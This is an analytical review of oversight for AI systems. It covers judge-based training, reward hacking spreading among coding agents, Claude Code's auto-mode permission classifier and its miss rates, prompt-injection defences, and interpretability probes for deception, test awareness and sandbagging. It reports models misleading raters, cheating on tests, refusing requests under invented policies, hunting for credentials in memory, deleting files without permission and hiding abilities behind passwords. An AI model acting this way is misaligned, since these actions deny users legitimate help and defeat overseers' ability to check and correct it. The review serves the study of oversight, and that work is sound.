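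Developers usually measure a judge's miss rate on outputs that nobody has optimised to pass. Training then reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including the bad answers it accepts. If those are easier to produce than good answers, the model learns to produce more of them, and the miss rate rises even though the judge has not changed.

Training a model on ratings from people or automated judges can raise its ratings without making its answers better. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues trained models against a reward model, which predicts the scores a more trusted judge would give. The predicted score kept rising, while the trusted judge's score rose at first and then fell. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues later showed that training on human approval can teach models to mislead the people rating them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's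 responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. The model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

Training a model on a judge's verdicts can make those verdicts almost worthless as evidence of correctness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, without showing it the correct answers. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. After training, it accepted 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones, which lowered the ratio to about 1.07.

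Other judges did not fix the problem. Even when models from three different families all had to approve an answer, they passed 55% of the wrong ones. Making the judge commit to its own solution before using the model's answer cut its acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the answer. This works only if the judge can solve the question itself. A judge of agents could similarly decide what a user's request allows before it reads the proposed command, although Zhou did not test that.

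Zhou's result is an extreme case, because the model had to answer without working through the problem and so was usually wrong. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step and got about 84% right, the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

Better judges stay more reliable as models train against them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against judges of various sizes, in 12 pairings. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and it fell under the weaker judges. The best judge accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at first and about half later in training. Most of the others ended up accepting more than three quarters. One answer that the best judge accepted was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and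 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training on the true answers instead of a judge's verdicts raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judge was not the only limit on the smaller model's improvement.

A judge's agreement with a trusted reference before training may not predict how reliable it remains once models are trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught two kinds of judge to imitate a larger reference judge, one that gave a score immediately and one that reasoned first. Both agreed with the reference to a similar degree. But models trained against the immediate scorers soon began to get lower scores from the reference judge, while models trained against the reasoning judges got very high ones.

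The second result was worse than it looked because the high-scoring models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. Both the reference judge and GPT-4.1, the usual judge on a public benchmark, wrongly gave these responses high scores. Researchers who relied on the reference judge alone would have reported a success.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy eventually collapsed while its reward from an automated evaluator kept rising. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. All of these experiments used small models, so their figures may not apply to frontier systems. But accuracy declined because training reinforces outputs that the judge mistakenly rates highly, and this does not depend on model size. Developers who train against a judge should measure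 its miss rate again on the trained model's outputs, with labels that were not used in training.

### How one wrong acceptance spreads

A bad label on one agent's work can change how other agents behave if they see it, even without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they could not complete. Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' work. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, even if it cheated. The figures below come from several experiments on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

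| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

An accepted cheat might influence other agents by showing them a method that works or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both. Many agents copied cheats marked as rejected, which suggests that the method matters. But they copied the same code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. In another experiment, agents saw no cheats, only a sentence saying the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. The check had verified only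 that the code passed some tests, but the agents behaved as if it gave them permission to break the rule.

The effect carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which no agent's work was labelled. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

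The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the check had already accepted it. A bad label was also hard to withdraw with the audit note, which reduced cheating in that experiment from 96% to 68%, still far above the rate for agents working alone.

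Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. It is unknown how often such a cascade would start by itself in ordinary work.

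Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might help too, but Vaid has not yet tested that.

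## Claude Code's auto mode: an automated judge in place of human approval

In manual mode, Claude Code stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model called the classifier makes most of these decisions, one action at a time. Enough data exists to compare the classifier's errors with those of the people it replaces.

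### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve hundreds of harmless commands tend to stop reading them, a problem developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A more revealing finding is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests. People seem to pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a long series of small ones, although the gap doesn't measure fatigue directly, because someone may reject a safe plan if they want the work done differently.

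Reviewers of finished code show a similar habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put less effort into their comments. The rise was tied to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date, so better agents probably don't explain it. Approval rates for changes written by humans fell over the same period.

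Even attentive users may be unable to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains.

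*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one, but a reviewer on the three-hundredth is likely to approve a malicious command without checking it.

Many users were already letting some commands run without review. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. For these users, auto mode adds a check where there was little or none.

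### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions before any of them reach the classifier. This table simplifies the rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes* as of November 2026.

| Action | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Searching the project's files | Runs |
| Matches a narrow rule the user wrote | Running the project's tests | Runs |
| Edits a file inside the project | Changing source code | Runs, except for some sensitive files |
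| Almost anything else | Running a shell command or contacting a website | Goes to the classifier |

The first three kinds of action run without evidence about the particular case. Reading a file changes nothing, and Anthropic reasons that users can review edits inside a project through version control, which keeps earlier versions. In the threshold formula, C is small for these actions, so they pass. Auto mode also suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

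The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same input and can overrule it.

Some rules are absolute. The classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code to an outsider, even if the user asks. Users who want to must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Users can override most other blocks, but only with a specific instruction. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared copy of the code. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action.

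A user's remark can be much less precise when it forbids an action than when it licenses one, much as GRADE lets weak evidence justify caution more readily than risk. If the user says "don't push", the classifier should block every push until the user lifts the ban, even if Claude believes a condition for lifting it has been met. However, the ban exists only in the conversation, so if Claude Code shortens a long session and drops that message, the classifier can no longer enforce it.

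### What the classifier can see

In the March version, the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are its commands and other requests to act. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Anthropic also removed the results of commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could plant instructions there. With both restored, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

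Without the results, the classifier can't determine some facts about an action. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, it can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up, or whose job it is. Anthropic has since restored some context. The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier.

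When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction looks to the second like a user's request, so everything in it seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user wanted.

A separate detector looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. If it finds a likely one, it lets the material through with a warning that tells the agent to be suspicious and return to the user's request. An uncertain detection is therefore enough for a warning, but the system considers blocking only when the agent tries to run a command. This seems reasonable, because reading hostile text does no damage by itself and any risky command it leads to should still reach the classifier. Blocking the material would also stop the agent from reading harmless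 pages that merely discuss such attacks.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a command, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If the classifier fails to reach a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, so the burden of proof is on the agent.

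When auto mode returns to manual approval, the hardest cases go to the person whose fatigue it was meant to relieve. That person may be more alert than usual, since a prompt after several blocks is rare and clearly signals trouble. But sometimes nobody is there to respond. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. Under the November rules, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can keep trying other routes.

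### Error rates in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary commands, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and reported results with and without the second stage.

| | False alarms, ordinary calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through, so an alarm becomes much stronger evidence of danger and a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from about 14 (91.5% / 6.6%) to about 6 (99.6% / 17%).

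The 17% is also imprecise, because with only 52 actions the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as consent to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

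This kind of mistake is hard to catch because there is some evidence of consent. A classifier that checks only whether the user wanted something like this will often approve the action. It also has to check whether the user accepted this particular consequence, which a short remark rarely establishes.

### People against the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

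| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired person's approval therefore adds little evidence to the classifier's. The testers' errors also seem to overlap with auto mode's, since they caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

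Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because every command in the comparison was dangerous.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and no real files were at risk. A developer responsible for a company's database might be more careful than someone paid to finish a task, so 13.6% may understate how well the people whose decisions matter most would do. Even testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the poor result. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which may have suited a classifier with written rules about them, whereas real overeager actions look more like sensible work.

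Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. Under GRADE, such observational evidence would start at low certainty.

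All these figures come from the company that sells the product, which was about to make auto mode the default. The gap in the experiment is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the exact rates deserve less confidence than if an independent group had chosen the commands and run the study. Outside testers who attacked auto mode mostly failed to get past it, though Willison (2026), a software developer, wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

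### How much risk is left

The number of dangerous commands that run depends on the miss rate and the base rate:

dangerous commands run = commands × base rate × miss rate

Nobody has published a reliable base rate, so suppose 1 in 1,000 commands needing approval is dangerous, or 10 in 10,000.

| Approval | Miss rate | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 9.5 |
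| Testers, all sessions | 86% | 8.6 |
| Auto mode, on the testers' commands | 11% | 1.1 |
| Auto mode, on the 52 real actions | 17% (9% to 30%) | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.0) |

A different base rate would multiply every number in the last column by the same factor. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the testers would let through 86 dangerous commands and auto mode would let through 11 to 17.

The lower risk comes with a small number of needless blocks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would wrongly block about 40 of the 10,000 commands, whereas manual approval would interrupt the user 10,000 times.

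If users reject 3% of safe commands, their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 (97% / 86%), so it is hardly evidence of safety. A pass from auto mode has a ratio of about 9 (99.6% / 11%), which raises the odds that a command is safe from 999 to 1 to about 9,000 to 1. Allowing the command is then right as long as a mistake would be less than about 9,000 times as bad as a needless block. If a needless block wastes a minute, the limit is a mistake that wastes 150 hours. With a miss rate of 30%, the worst rate consistent with the March data, the limit falls to about 56 hours. Wiping a company's production database could easily exceed both limits.

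By the same method, using only the first stage would cause about 810 more false alarms per 10,000 commands and stop about one more dangerous command. Dropping the second stage would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous command were at least about 800 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for work on a live payment system but not for a weekend project, so one setting is unlikely to suit both.

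Auto mode could also increase total harm by encouraging people to run agents more. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the testers' miss rate, users would have to run about eight times as many commands to cancel out auto mode's advantage. Anthropic found that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, which suggests that the real increase in commands is much smaller. But when an agent works overnight, people may not notice a mistake until morning.

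### When the request is ambiguous

The classifier does far worse when the user's request leaves the limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to delete old code branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. Each environment contained things the agent was allowed to change and similar things it was not, such as another user's jobs. The requests ranged from instructions that named a single target to remarks like "those stale items could use attention".

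| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

More than a third of the unsafe actions never reached the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. The agent was using the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade the check. The file was inside the project, where edits went through automatically because they were assumed to be harmless or easy to reverse.

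The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It passed 70% of the unsafe ones and 68% of the safe ones, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave the overseer almost no evidence about whether an action was safe. Auto mode as a whole became stricter but no more accurate when the request concerned a live system rather than a development one. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

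Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately wrote ambiguous requests and most real work is not ambiguous. They also tested only one version of Claude Code with one agent model, and they used another Claude model to label the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

A later study examined another problem with the labels. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same requests to newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. For 132 of them, the rule that made the action wrong was not in the request or anything else the agent had read. For instance, a request to delete old files didn't say that the user meant only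 their own.

Anthropic tells its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, so it should have blocked many of these actions even though nobody had stated a rule against them. The newer Claude Code classifier missed 13 of 24 unpermitted actions (54%, 95% interval 35% to 72%). It also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%), so it still barely distinguished the two groups. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, it missed 10 one time and 16 another.

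The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the project the agent could touch.

| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger checker models didn't give a similar improvement. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with them. Claude Code missed only one, but because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

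Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an action outside it. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

Some errors remained because the checker lacked facts rather than rules. Yang and colleagues also ran several models through a common procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. Even with the scope stated, these models missed 60% of the wrong job cancellations when they saw only the commands, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job. Adding the results of earlier commands cut this to 4%. Anthropic removes those results to protect the classifier from planted instructions, but removing them also causes this kind of error. Claude Code could avoid this conflict by looking up the owner itself and giving the classifier only that fact, as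 it already does for unsaved work.

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, but real users may not know in advance what to rule out. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Asking the user when the scope is unclear would avoid some guesswork but cause more interruptions.

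### What people should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a company depends on), and some customers do. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when working on these systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before Claude posts code reviews to colleagues on his behalf.

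This advice makes sense only if the personal review is much better than the testers' 13.6%. The 39% rejection rate for plans is somewhat encouraging, since people seem to engage with rare, important decisions. Sending them only a few such decisions should help, but nobody has measured how many dangerous commands careful experts catch on their own systems. Experience may also change how people supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often.

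On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The August results cover only Claude Code. Under GRADE, they are indirect evidence for the other apps, because the actions may differ and users may have nothing like version control to undo a mistake.

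## Interpretability readouts: measuring a model's internals

Auto mode's classifier judges an agent by its commands and the user's words, so it can miss anything they don't reveal. An interpretability readout comes from the model's activations, so in principle it could show that a model recognises a test or is hiding an ability, even if nothing in its text does. However, it is hard to establish what a given reading means.

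### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a list of often thousands of numbers for every token. To build a probe for deception, developers collect examples labelled honest or deceptive, run the model on them and record the activations at one layer. They then look for weights that separate the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation (x) by its weight (w), adds up the results and a constant (b), and converts the total into a probability:

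score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b was −1. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would give a score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. Activations of 0.5 and 1 would give a score of −1 and a probability of 27%. With a cutoff of 50%, the probe would raise an alarm only for the first pair. Running the probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

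A probe can rely on any difference between the two groups of examples it is trained on. If the deceptive examples mention money more often, the probe may detect talk about money instead of deception, and testing it on more examples from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

### Changing the activations

A probe only finds a correlation. To learn whether a pattern of activations affects what a model does, researchers have to change the pattern. In steering, they add or subtract it while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

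In their review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe three tests of a claim that a model component causes a behaviour. Removing the component should disrupt the behaviour (necessity), keeping only that component active should preserve it (sufficiency), and changing the component should have little effect on other behaviours (specificity). They recommend repeating the first two tests on random components, because disturbing a model almost anywhere can change its output.

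Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows why a correlation can be hard to interpret. An early version of the model lacked the credentials it needed for a task and searched for them in the memory of a running program. A pattern that researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Moderately strengthening this pattern made the model more likely to refuse, and weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model stuck to ordinary methods.

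In another experiment, steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. An overseer might have found a reading of "peaceful" or "relaxed" reassuring.

### Three kinds of support for a readout

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe separates labelled examples | The activations carry information related to the label | Whether the probe detects the property or something that accompanies it |
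| Changing the activations changes behaviour more than random changes do | The activations influence the behaviour | How often a reading is wrong |
| Readings are right on new cases with known answers | A miss rate and a false-alarm rate | Whether those rates hold in other conditions |

These could serve as grades, but they don't form a single ranking. A probe can detect deception without measuring anything that causes it. Error rates on known cases matter most for deciding whether to pause an agent. Interventions matter more for explaining the agent's behavior or trying to change it.

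A correlation may be enough to choose which transcripts people should read. But before a probe allows or blocks anything by itself, its developers need to know its error rates in conditions like those in which they will use it.

### Reading the strength of clinical evidence

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations…* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models' activations indicate how well supported a medical claim is. The study covered 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters: 12 general models, six adapted to medicine and four trained to reason. Tayebi Arasteh compiled 45,134 claims from six public sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale from high to very low.

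For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a linear probe on the last-token activations for 14,425 graded claims and tested it on 3,093 others. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim with a given grade scores higher for that grade than a randomly chosen claim without it. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probe figures are medians across models.

| Method and test | AUROC |
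|---|---|
| Probe, new claims from the same sources | 71.8 |
| Probe trained on shuffled grades | 44.8 |
| Probe, within a single source | 59.9 |
| Probe, medical topics left out of training | 58.0 |
| Probe, grading framework left out of training | 52.0 |
| Classifier that used only the claim's wording | 78.9 |

The activations contained information about the grades, but a simple classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences did better than any of the probes. Adding the activations to that classifier did not improve it for any of the 22 models. When trained on two grading frameworks and tested on a third, the probe did no better than chance. It had mostly learned the vocabulary that goes with each grade in these sources rather than the strength of the evidence.

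Steering gave no sign of a causal role either. In six models, pushing activations along the direction associated with evidence strength changed the models' expressed certainty no more than pushing along a random direction did.

Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to grade the claims. Their answers were right 22% of the time, compared with 47% for the probes. But the probes' accuracy was slightly below the 48.5% that always answering "low" would have achieved, since 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The probes did rank the claims better than the models' answers did. Their correlation with the true order was 0.34, while the models' answers had almost no correlation with it (−0.03).

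Even this comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of graded claims, while the models saw at most eight examples. About 96% of the graded claims came from one database of trials, where the grade depended on how a trial's estimated risk of bias ranked against the others. One sentence about a trial's result gives a model little information about that ranking. The study is a good reason not to rely on the grades these models output, but it is weak evidence that the right grade is present in their internals and missing from their answers.

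It provides even less evidence about AI safety, because the probes measured a property of medical claims, not of a model's conduct, and no model had any reason to conceal anything. But the controls would be useful for safety probes too. If counting words in the transcripts detects deception as well as a deception probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything hidden.

### Probes in Gemini

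Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them on labelled requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them under conditions that differed from the training data. The table compares a plain linear probe with the probe they selected for further tests and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as an automated judge.

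| | Plain probe | Selected probe | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks inside very long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

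The plain probe failed on long requests because it averages over every token. If 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. But the longer a text is, the more likely it is to have a high maximum score by chance. One design that relied on maximum scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long requests.

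How strong an alarm is as evidence also depends on what else might have caused it, and a single grade for the selected probe would hide this. For short attacks, the probe's alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 130 when the alternative is an ordinary coding request, but only about 14 when the alternative is a harmless security question.

When they chose the probe's cutoff, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because ordinary requests are far more common than attacks, a missed attack can still count as worse than a false alarm under this weighting. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as about 100 times as bad as one false alarm.

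The probe can also decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to the judge, much as a doctor orders another test when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. In one test, sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. This arrangement comes close to letting a readout license an action by itself, since the model can answer without the judge's review if the probe's score is low enough. The action is small, though, and the developers had measured the probe's errors on thousands of known cases. They also warn that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

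### Signs that a model recognises a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises the test. Anthropic looked for such recognition in its automated behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, after removing transcripts whose scenario openly mentioned an evaluation. It trained a version of the model, called an activation verbaliser, to describe activations in words. A grader then checked whether the descriptions mentioned a test.

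In one scenario, a simulated user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium on an illegal marketplace. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, while the verbaliser's output described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

The estimate depends on the unit of counting. About 29% of conversations showed signs of unstated awareness, but only 7.6% of turns showed any awareness, stated or unstated. A conversation can have many turns, and presumably one turn showing awareness is enough for the whole conversation to count. A majority of complete test transcripts, which can contain several conversations, had some unstated awareness, but some of those transcripts ended with a debriefing that discussed the evaluation.

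A verbaliser can invent details, so some of these readings may be false. As a check, Anthropic applied it to about 2,700 turns of its staff's ordinary coding sessions, and its readings showed test awareness in only seven (0.3%). Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 7.6%. However, the tests were more dramatic than ordinary coding, and the verbaliser might produce more false readings in dramatic situations, even real ones. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

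In an earlier version of the model, Anthropic also suppressed patterns associated with being tested or monitored. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but it remained below the rates of two previous Claude models without suppression. Suppression had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. This suggests that recognising tests made the model look somewhat better than it was but did not account for most of its good results.

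Anthropic used the 29% figure to qualify its behavioural evidence, and the finding did not license anything by itself. That seems appropriate for a readout without known error rates. Investigators may similarly use a polygraph to decide what to ask next, even where a court excludes the results.

### The auditing game

Outside assessors often have to judge a model by its behaviour alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works when a model hides its abilities (sandbagging). A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained some models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to tell the sandbagging models from the decoys.

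The blue team misjudged most of the models. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts did not work well because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. Deception probes were more promising, but the decoys' odd behavior caused false positives, and the blue team found the probes' readings hard to trust.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the hidden abilities of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The study had too few models to estimate detection rates. The red team had also directly trained the sandbagging models to underperform, so the results may not carry over to a model that works out for itself when to hide an ability.

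### Should safety assessments require access to internals?

The game's results support giving assessors access to more than a model's outputs. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that the most promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. Without that access, an assessor may be unable to tell a weak model from a strong one pretending to be weak. The Mythos Preview results also support deeper access, since the transcripts alone would have shown much less test awareness.

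*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that researchers do not yet understand models' internals well enough to evaluate safety rigorously from them, and that practically all useful assessments are behavioural. This is a good objection to approving a model because its probes look normal, but a weaker one to giving assessors access to internals. Assessors can use internals to find problems that they then confirm in other ways, and they need access to test how reliable a readout is.

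Poor transfer is a more practical problem. The clinical probes failed on a new grading framework, and the plain Gemini probe failed on long requests. So an assessor who receives a finished probe also needs a way to test it on the model and tasks being assessed.

Convincing readouts can also arise by chance, especially when software searches through many possibilities. Kramár and colleagues had an AI system generate about 2,500 probe designs, and they suspect that much of the early improvement came from lucky random starting points. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's training flagged a transcript if a pattern was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. If it had tracked 100 unrelated patterns this way, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would have triggered at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic used the flags to select transcripts for further review. Software grouped the flagged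 transcripts and discarded uninteresting groups, and people reviewed the most concerning ones. Anthropic also never used these readings directly as a training signal, which avoids teaching a model to produce reassuring activations.

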